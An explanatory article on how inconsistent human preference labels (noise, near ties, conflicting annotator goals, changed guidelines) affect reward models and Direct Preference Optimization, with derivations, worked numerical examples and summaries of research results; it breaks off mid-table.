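# When Inconsistent Preference Data Makes Language Models Worse

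## How models are trained on preferences, and what makes the data inconsistent

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then usually applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. The developer then collects many human judgements about which of two answers is better and uses them to shift the model towards the answers people pick. Developers use comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one themselves. The starting model is the model just before preference training.

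Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. Typically the starting model writes both answers and a paid annotator chooses between them, though another language model can choose instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had each labeller rank between four and nine answers at once, so each ranking gave between six and thirty-six pairs. The labels record which answer was preferred, but often not why or by how much.

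### Scores, reward models and the penalty

To learn from pairs, a developer needs some assumption about where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that real preferences violate two assumptions in the formula: that only the difference between scores matters, and that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

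This model already allows for contradictory labels. When two answers' scores differ by 1, about 27 labels in 100 go to the lower-scoring answer. Those minority labels carry information, because their frequency shows how close the two answers are. So inconsistent data isn't necessarily bad, but contradictions that arise in other ways cause trouble.

The older route from pairs to a trained model has two stages. First the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score. Training minimises, over all the pairs,

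−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)),

a quantity that shrinks as the gap grows in the direction of the label. Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had both stages, along with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

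average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones in its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

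The exact solution to this objective gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and equally good, but bad labels have raised the score of one by 0.5. The odds in favour of that answer become about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 148 to 1 at β = 0.1. When β is small, a small error in the score can therefore make the model choose one answer almost every time.

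### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the model: each one equals β log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the trained model and π₀ its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

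−log σ( β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(dispreferred) / π₀(dispreferred)] ).

This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Papers on it call the starting model the reference model.

The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the dispreferred answer's down. It pushes harder on pairs that the model currently orders the wrong way round, because each pair is weighted by σ(implicit score of the dispreferred answer − implicit score of the preferred one). At the first step the trained model and the starting model are identical, so every pair has weight 0.5. Later, a pair whose implicit scores differ by 2 has weight 0.12 if the model's ordering agrees with the label and 0.88 if it disagrees.

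"The wrong way round" here means contrary to the label, which may itself be wrong. If it is, and the model has learned the right ordering from other pairs, the mislabeled pair pushes the model about seven times as hard as a correctly labeled pair with the same gap. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

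### Kinds of inconsistency

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the problems of preference data into heterogeneity (people have different preferences), distinguishability (some answers are too close to tell apart) and noise (labels are wrong). Finer categories help in judging whether errors cancel. A useful test is to imagine a hundred more people labelling the same pair.

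A tired annotator comparing two answers about the capital of Australia may choose Sydney over Canberra despite knowing better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for cases like this, where inattention, unclear guidelines or error hides a true label. The noise rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose label is the reverse of the correct one. Labels from a hundred more annotators would correct a random slip, so the idea that noise cancels out is most plausible here. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this, which are that annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use a labelling interface that doesn't distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and pooling the labels recovers the signal. But slips aren't always random. If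 hurried annotators tend to click on whichever answer comes first, their errors favour that answer, and more labels from hurried annotators won't remove the bias.

Now suppose both answers are right, such as "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra." The annotator still has to pick one, and a hundred annotators might split about evenly. A low-margin pair like this has no correct label to reverse, so ε means little here. Some projects let annotators record that a preference is weak or absent. In MultiPref, a dataset described in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators could declare a tie or mark an answer as only slightly better. But once a developer reduces these judgments to "preferred" and "dispreferred", a faint preference can't be told apart from an overwhelming one.

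Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. Given two answers on how to poach an egg, a nervous beginner picks the full page with reasons, and a cook already at the stove picks the four-line version. This is a preference conflict, and neither person has made a mistake. Collecting more labels wouldn't resolve it, because the result would depend on how many beginners the developer had hired. Zhang and colleagues list ten causes of such disagreement in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. One of their real prompts asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Two answers read the request differently, both reasonably: in one, the model describes itself as a robust server, and in the other it shows a database command prompt and waits.

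Ghafouri and colleagues add a case that looks the same in the data but needs a different fix. Two annotators both look for the more "helpful" answer, but one takes the word to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The question is ambiguous, so the developer should rewrite the instructions before concluding that people's values differ. Asking each annotator the same question twice won't expose the problem, since each may answer consistently.

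Preference data can be inconsistent even when annotators agree with each other, because different criteria can favour different answers. Suppose a user locked out of his own shed asks how to pick the lock. An annotator told to choose the more helpful answer picks the one with the steps, but the same annotator might pick a refusal if told to choose the less harmful one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons under separate instructions, let crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit, and trained on the mixture. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that the harmlessness comparisons in that data favour short refusals, while the helpfulness comparisons favour detail.

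Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, formally define a pair of answers as conflicting when at least two criteria assign it opposite labels. They write the two resulting DPO losses as exact negatives of each other, which isn't quite right. The gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions, but they are equal in size only when the model gives both answers the same implicit score. When it scores one answer higher, the label that prefers the other answer produces the larger gradient.

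A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three answers to one prompt A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. Because this example is symmetric, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, even though each pairwise comparison has a two-to-one majority. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second component to the score gap that can represent cycles.

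It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain models of random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But a dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a literal cycle, and neither can a single labeller's ranking.

Finally, the labelling guidelines may change. In March they might tell annotators to prefer answers that send every medical question to a doctor, and in September to prefer answers that explain first and refer second. The March labels were correct when they were made, but many of them now favour the wrong answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an ongoing problem in safety work at OpenAI, where data goes out of date as guidelines change. The InstructGPT labelling instructions also changed during the project. *Right Now,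 Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO assumes preferences are fixed, so outdated labels act as noise in training. The paper's remedy, which requires only a date on each label, is to multiply a label's weight by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of age. At γ = 0.95, a label twenty steps older than another counts a little over a third as much.

Opposite labels on the same two answers could come from a mistake, a near tie, a difference in taste or a change in the labeling rules. Telling these causes apart takes information that many datasets lack, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions, the date, or a second label from the same person.

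### Worse than what?

Suppose a developer has 60,000 pairs and distrusts 15,000 of them. She trains one model on all 60,000 and a second, from the same starting model, on the 45,000 she trusts. A judge then compares answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one model's answer over the other's, so 50% means no difference. These are her (invented) results:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
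|---|---|
| All 60,000 pairs against the starting model | 58% |
| The trusted 45,000 against the starting model | 66% |
| All 60,000 pairs against the trusted 45,000 | 42% |

Training on all the pairs improved the starting model, but training on the cleaned dataset improved it more. The 15,000 doubtful pairs the developer paid to have labeled therefore had negative marginal value, meaning that adding them gave a worse model than leaving them out.

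If both models had won 66% against the starting model, the doubtful pairs would have been waste, because they would have used money and computing time without making the model much better or worse. If the model trained on everything had won only 46% against the starting model, the result would have been net harm, meaning that preference training left the model worse than it was before. Net harm doesn't imply negative marginal value, either. If the model trained only on the trusted pairs had won 43%, the doubtful pairs would have helped a little, even though training on everything still made the model worse than the starting model.

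The developer could also correct the 15,000 labels instead of discarding the pairs, which would give another baseline that people often confuse with the cleaned dataset. If that gave 70%, the gap between 58% and 70% would measure how much the bad labels lowered the result compared with correct ones. It wouldn't show that she should have discarded the pairs, because if the trusted pairs alone had reached only 55%, she'd have been right to keep the rest despite their errors.

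Whether preference data makes a model worse also depends on the measure, since the same pairs can improve results on one measure and hurt them on another. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The comparison model matters too, because the starting model isn't always independent of the preference data. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the preferred answers, so it has already learned from the dataset under test. Every result in the following sections is therefore given with its comparison.

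## Theory: when contradictory labels only slow learning

Suppose that 80% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and that a faulty interface reverses 30% of all labels at random, regardless of what the answers contain. The annotator prefers A and the interface records it correctly 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. The annotator prefers B and the interface reverses the label to A 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. In total, 62% of the labels favour A, so A keeps its majority, though a smaller one than the original 80%.

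In general, if p is the true chance that an annotator prefers A and ε is the noise rate, the share of labels for A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The share of labels for A minus one half equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). When ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the share stays on the same side of one half as p. Random flips therefore pull every preference towards 50% without reversing any, which is the main argument for the view that noise cancels out.

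The formula carries over to trained models. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that with unlimited data the best solution under DPO reproduces the flipped probability, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same result for reward models. Liang and colleagues consider this a flaw in DPO, since the fitted probability is wrong by 2ε times the distance between p and one half. At 30% flips, a 90% preference becomes 66%. A model fitted to 66% is underconfident but still ranks the two answers correctly. Wang and colleagues also show how to recover the clean score gap from the noisy one if ε is known, and several corrected losses use this idea.

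Contradictions from people's ordinary uncertainty don't cause this shrinkage. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of statistical work showing that maximum likelihood, the method behind the reward-model loss, recovers the true scores when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### How much data the flips cost

If each label for A counts as +1 and each label for B as −1, the average of n labels is about 2p − 1, with a random error of about 1/√n when p is close to one half. Flips multiply the average by 1 − 2ε but leave the random error almost unchanged, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the preference as reliably as before.

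| Noise rate | Worth of 10,000 noisy pairs, in clean pairs | Noisy pairs needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | 15,600 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 27,800 |
| 30% | 1,600 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 400 | 250,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The loss is much bigger than the number of wrong labels suggests. If 30% of 10,000 labels are flipped, a developer who could find and delete the 3,000 wrong ones would have 7,000 clean pairs. If she leaves them in, the whole dataset is only as informative as 1,600 clean pairs. Each wrong label cancels a right one, which leaves a surplus of 4,000 right labels, but the random error is still that of 10,000 labels.

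These figures are exact only for close pairs. When 95% of annotators agree, a label with a 30% chance of being flipped carries about 3.5% of the information in a clean one, rather than 16%. This is because clean labels for such pairs have little random error, which also means that few of them are needed.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer with 45,000 trusted pairs and 15,000 doubtful ones. Suppose the trusted labels contain no flips, the doubtful ones have a noise rate of 40%, and she weights all pairs equally. The doubtful pairs then add only 0.2 × 15,000 = 3,000 to the signal, but their full share of random error. All 60,000 pairs together are worth 48,000² / 60,000 = 38,400 clean ones, which is 6,600 fewer than the trusted pairs alone. At a noise rate of 10% they would be worth 54,150, and adding the doubtful pairs helps as long as their noise rate is below about 27%. If she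 knew the rate was 40% and gave the doubtful pairs a fifth of the normal weight, they would add the equivalent of 600 clean pairs.

So even under these favourable assumptions, adding noisy pairs can make the model worse. Net harm is less of a concern under the same assumptions, because the labels are still right more often than wrong, and with enough of them the model learns the right ranking.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a version of this for trained language models. They change the DPO loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average, and then bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best achievable. The shortfall is at most of the order of

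(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep the shortfall fixed as ε rises, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the simple calculation. The proof assumes that the developer knows the noise rate, that the model is log-linear (roughly, that only its last layer changes), and that the starting model's answers cover the relevant range of features.

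The bound also applies only to the corrected loss. In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier provided the true scores. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 with the flipped labels and 0.99 with clean ones. The corrected loss also reached 0.99 with the flipped labels. The noisy data still contained enough information for this task, but ordinary DPO didn't fully use it.

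Developers sometimes flip labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. In randomised response, a program reverses each label with a known probability so that nobody can be sure what a given annotator chose. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) studies how to estimate scores from such labels. At a privacy budget of 1, the program reverses about 27% of labels, which makes 10,000 labels about as informative as 2,100 ordinary ones. These flips are random and the developer knows their rate, which is seldom true of human error.

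### One pair with many votes

The clearest way to see what DPO does with contradictions is to give it a single pair with n labels, of which a favour answer A. Write m for the margin, the implicit score of A minus that of B. The total loss is

−a log σ(m) − (n − a) log σ(−m).

It is lowest when σ(m) = a/n, which means that

m = ln(a / (n − a)).

If five of ten labels favour A, the best margin is ln 1 = 0. At the start of training every label has weight 0.5, so the five labels for A and the five for B cancel exactly and the model does not change. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) likewise notes that if annotators are evenly split, the Bradley–Terry model implies that both answers have the same reward. But DPO measures the margin relative to the starting model, so if that model was already 20 times as likely to write A as B, an even vote leaves it 20 times as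 likely.

If seven of ten labels favour A, the best margin is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Dividing the margin by β and taking the exponential gives the factor by which the odds of A over B rise. This factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000, at β = 0.1, but only 5.4 at β = 0.5.

The developer might want a shift of that size if 70% of people really prefer A, but ten votes are a small sample. If people are evenly divided, ten votes will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. In those cases, the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of nearly 5,000 or more, and chance determines the direction.

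With a single label, a equals n and the formula has no finite answer, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify this as a reason DPO overfits. If all the labels on a pair agree, the best solution gives the losing answer a probability of zero for any positive β, the parameter that is supposed to keep the model near its starting point. Labels can all agree even when people are divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time.

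Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older two-stage method suffers less from this, because in practice reward models don't reach the infinite scores that would best fit unanimous labels. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores underfitted, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model still has some effect. Stopping DPO early has a similar effect. They also propose IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one. Its optimum for a single label is a finite margin of one half, though at β = 0.1 this still changes the odds by a factor of about 150, which is a lot for one person's opinion.

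### Averaging over different pairs

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so errors have to cancel across different pairs. This can work if the model treats similar pairs alike. A wrong label on one question about European capitals is then outweighed by correct labels on others.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. In their setting, each answer is one of two tokens. One token is right for half of the prompts, and the other is right for the rest. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, which one can picture as a direction in space. Im and Li assume that the embeddings of each group of prompts cluster around a different direction.

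The first step of training moves the model along the difference between the average embedding of prompts labelled for one token and the average embedding of prompts labelled for the other. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε but, on average, doesn't change its direction. Random variation still changes the direction slightly in any one dataset, but this effect shrinks as the number of pairs N grows. A new prompt near the centre of its cluster therefore still gets the right ranking.

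The theorem bounds the error rate, which is the share of new prompts for which training has failed to move the odds towards the preferred answer. With high probability this stays close to zero for every noise rate up to

½ − (a constant) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. As N grows, the limit approaches one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the cost from the simple calculation appears here too. Loose clusters raise it further.

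At a noise rate of exactly one half, the expected error is exactly 50%. This is because reversing every label in a dataset produces a model with the opposite rankings, so the expected errors at noise rates ε and 1 − ε must add up to one.

The theorem has restrictive assumptions. Training must stop after a limited number of steps, before the boundary between the clusters has turned far from its initial direction, so the model has no time to fit individual labels. The clusters must also be well separated, and each answer must be a single token, which leaves out most of what makes chat data hard, such as long answers that share most of their words.

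The constants are also very loose. The formal version requires the cosine of half the angle between the clusters to be below one fifth, and the tangent of that half-angle to be at most √(log N). Both conditions can hold only if N is above about 26 billion, far more examples than any preference dataset contains. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing the shape of the curve, which is flat at first and falls steeply as the noise rate nears one half, than for predicting the noise rate at which a given dataset fails.

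Im and Li's experiments show the same shape with ordinary amounts of data. In simulations with 200, 600 and 2,000 points, larger samples and tighter clusters kept accuracy high under more noise. They then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which consist of statements with very short answers. The two groups of embeddings lie far apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate) and closer together for "desire to remove safety precautions". Im and Li flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained for two epochs (passes through the data) at β = 0.1, and averaged ten runs.

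Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high up to a higher noise rate for the well-separated behaviour. For the other it began its steady decline sooner. The choice of model mattered as well:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model, which had the largest separation, withstood the flips best on both behaviours, and the 3B model did worst. So how much label noise is tolerable depends partly on the model, and a stronger starting model may still learn from labels that are too noisy for a weaker one. The experiment compares each model with the same model trained on fewer wrong labels, and it measures only whether the model ranks short answers correctly, not whether it writes worse text after training.

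### When the errors fail to average out

All of these results depend on the flips being unrelated to what the answers say. Suppose a quarter of a dataset concerns medical doses, and annotators get 80% of those labels wrong and all the others right. The overall noise rate is only 20%, but most labels are wrong on nearly every question about doses, and collecting more labels from the same annotators strengthens the model's preference for the wrong answers. Im and Li remark that if each pair has its own chance of being flipped, their theorem should apply with the average rate. That is reasonable if those chances are unrelated to content, but in this example the 20% average hides the 80% error rate on doses.

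The dataset must also contain enough comparisons for each thing the model is supposed to learn. At a 45% noise rate, 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 100 clean ones, and if they cover 50 subjects, that leaves two per subject. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a dataset of 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory, though the fit was slightly looser. For noisy labels, the theory predicts this trend only once there are more comparisons, and the paper suggests that the extra comparisons are needed to average out the noise. The labels in this test came from the Bradley–Terry model, which puts most of the reversals on close pairs, where a wrong ranking does little harm, so reversing a third of the labels at random would be a harsher test.

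The model must also be able to represent what the labels imply. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error in DPO: too little data, too small a network, and preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. More data reduces the first and a larger network reduces the second, but neither removes the third. Scores can reproduce a set of preferences only if the gaps between responses add up. The gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Wills and colleagues point out that preferences can break this rule even when they contain no cycle.

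Random flips can break it too, even if the clean preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Take four answers whose true scores are 5, 4, 2 and 0. Annotators compare the 5 with the 0, the 4 with the 2, and the 2 with the 0, but never the 5 with the 4. Now flip 30% of the labels. The flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones:

| Comparison | True gap | Gap fitted to unlimited noisy labels |
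|---|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 4 against 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 2 against 0 | 2 | 0.63 |

Relative to the worst answer, the best one now has a fitted score of 0.83, and the second best has 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26. The model correctly ranks every pair that annotators compared, but it ranks the second-best answer above the best. More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this, though enough direct comparisons between the top two answers would. The guarantee that flips never reverse a preference therefore holds for each comparison on its own and doesn't automatically extend to pairs that nobody compared.

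Finally, the model must not memorise individual labels. When a pair has many labels, their pushes balance at the right margin. But if a pair's only label is wrong, no other label counters it, and the push continues until the model fits the mistake. Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both warn that DPO makes this worse by giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. A short run at a low learning rate may end before this matters much, but a long run over the same pairs gives a large model time to learn the mistakes.

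### Coin-flip labels in a finite dataset

If a coin flip decides the single label on each of 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, the first training step averages zero over all possible sets of labels. But the developer has only one of those sets, and in it the pairs' contributions to that step don't sum to zero.

How far 10,000 coin-flip labels move a model depends on what the model can learn. If it could learn only a preference for longer or shorter answers, it would hardly move, because the longer answer would win about 5,000 times, give or take 50. But a large language model has billions of parameters and can usually find some detail that distinguishes the two answers in a pair. It can then fit each coin flip separately, and the DPO loss keeps falling as it does so. If the updates from different pairs point in unrelated directions, 10,000 of them add up to a movement about 100 times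 as long as a single update, in a direction that depends on how the coins landed.

There is a plausible argument, though not a proof, that such a movement makes a good model worse. Shifting probability between two equally good answers does no harm in itself. The harm would come from side effects, because the model uses the same weights for arithmetic, grammar and everything else it does. When a model is already good at something, most small random changes to those weights are neutral or harmful, since earlier training has already found many of the helpful ones. A competent model therefore sits near a peak of performance. Random steps in opposite directions cancel in the linear term, but the curvature term remains, and it is negative near a peak. The expected drop in performance grows with the square of the movement, so doubling the movement roughly quadruples the drop.

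Ranking accuracy wouldn't reveal this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained entirely on random labels ended up near chance. This shows that they learned nothing about quality, but not whether a language model would lose other abilities. Wills and colleagues point out that correct rankings don't guarantee better text either, because likelihood displacement can occur even when the ranking is right. The lost probability must move to other outputs, and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* shows that in theory a DPO optimum can put much of it on tokens that never appear in the training data.

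The idea of side effects has some experimental support. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models with DPO and IPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their scores fell significantly below the supervised fine-tuned model's on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that the comparisons had little to do with those skills. But the labels weren't random, so the result shows only that preference training can damage abilities it doesn't address.

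The argument is weaker in some circumstances. Many directions in a large network barely affect its output, and a strong penalty (a high β) or an early stop keeps the model from moving far. If the model starts out poor at the task, it is far from its best performance, so a random push might help it almost as often as it hurts. If this reasoning is right, coin-flip labels should do little damage in a short run with a high β and more in a long run with a low β, especially to a model that was good to begin with.

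## Theory: when contradictory labels change what is learned

The guarantees so far apply when errors fall at random on all kinds of answers and the model can represent the preferences the labels imply. These conditions may fail because the model cannot express those preferences or because the labels come from people who want different things. A larger dataset may then only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

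### Preferences the model can't express

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt independently. Training can't do this in any language model, because even billions of weights are few compared with the number of possible prompts and answers. Raising the probability of one answer therefore changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out the consequences in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

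Any setting of the weights gives each answer an implicit score, β log(π/π₀). Some combinations of scores are out of reach, because no setting of the weights produces them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO with unlimited data finds the reachable scores that minimise

the sum over all pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true choice probability, predicted choice probability).

If the model can represent the true scores, this sum can be zero, and how often each pair appears makes no difference. Otherwise the model must fit some pairs incorrectly, and these tend to be the rare ones.

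The smallest example has one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The model has a single adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. At θ = 0 each answer has probability one third, so the average reward is 1.00. A negative θ favours the best answer, so the model can improve.

With β = 1, the implicit scores differ by simple multiples of θ, and no single value reproduces all three true gaps:

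| Gap | True value | Model's value | θ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle minus best | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| Best minus worst | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| Middle minus worst | 1 | θ | 1 |

Gopalan and colleagues tried a dataset with 5 comparisons of the middle and best answers, 5 of the best and worst, and 50 of the middle and worst. DPO settled at θ = 0.40. The middle answer's probability rose to 47%, the worst answer's fell slightly to 32%, and the best answer's was the lowest at 21%. Training did net harm, since the average reward fell from the starting model's 1.00 to 0.895.

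All the labels in this example follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, in exactly the expected proportions, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss. The harm arises because 50 of the 60 comparisons leave out the best answer, and the model can't learn that the middle answer beats the worst without also moving probability away from the best. With 10 comparisons of each pair instead, θ is −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17. Changing β wouldn't prevent the harm from the lopsided dataset, because it rescales θ without changing its sign, and any positive θ gives an average reward below 1.00.

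Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the score of every answer in the dataset. A constraint stops the offsets from affecting the direction in which two-stage training would move the model, at least for small moves. In the example, the constraint requires the middle and best answers to have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 on both and θ = −0.5 give scores of exactly 1, 2 and 0. The pair counts then no longer affect the result, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

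Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat comparisons, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. DPO lowered accuracy on law questions from 27.3% to 23.6% and on history questions from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised both. AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, the settings that most limit what a model can express. These results fit the theory, but they don't prove that limited expressiveness caused DPO's weaker results. AuxDPO's offsets can adjust separately for each pair, so they may also compensate for wrong labels.

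### Uneven noise in the same example

The figures in the next table, which aren't from the paper, come from minimising the same DPO loss at β = 1, with 10 comparisons of each pair, after replacing some of the clean labels with coin flips.

| Pairs with coin-flip labels | θ | Probability of the best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| All three | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
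| Middle–best and best–worst | 0.15 | 28% | 0.95 |
| Middle–worst only | −0.61 | 54% | 1.25 |

When coin flips decide every label, training leaves the model where it started, so the data is useless. When they decide only the labels for the two pairs that include the best answer, training makes the model worse than it was before. The coin-flip labels pull θ towards zero and the clean middle–worst labels pull it towards 1, so no labels pull it below zero any more. Training on the clean dataset produced the ranking best, worst, middle, but training on this one produces middle, worst, best.

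Milder noise also makes θ positive if more than about 36% of the labels on those two pairs are wrong and the rest of the data is clean, even though a majority of labels on every pair can still favour the better answer. Flips spread evenly over all three pairs leave θ negative at any rate below one half. At 30%, they reduce the gain, to an average reward of 1.06.

Discarding the 20 coin-flip pairs would have made the developer's model worse still. Training on the 10 clean middle–worst pairs alone gives θ = 1 and an average reward of 0.85. The coin-flip labels helped because they kept θ a little lower, but she needed correct labels on those pairs. In the last row of the table, noise improves the model because it weakens the labels that were pushing θ in the wrong direction.

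Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage training avoids the clean-label failure. A separate reward model can give the three answers their true scores, and reinforcement learning then searches for the θ with the highest reward after the penalty. In the example, this gives a θ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42, regardless of the pair counts.

That defence assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards, and uneven noise undermines this assumption. In the dataset where coin flips label both pairs that include the best answer, a reward model with a free score for each answer scores the middle one highest, and reinforcement learning on those scores lowers the average reward to about 0.94. A more flexible language model, whose three probabilities could all be set freely in training, would reach 1.09 because it could at least avoid the worst answer. With clean labels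 it would reach 1.58.

### People who want different things

When people disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their labels, however flexible the model is. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions she had. They prove that if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others.

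Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels every pair honestly. The shares of wins, added up instead of averaged, are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

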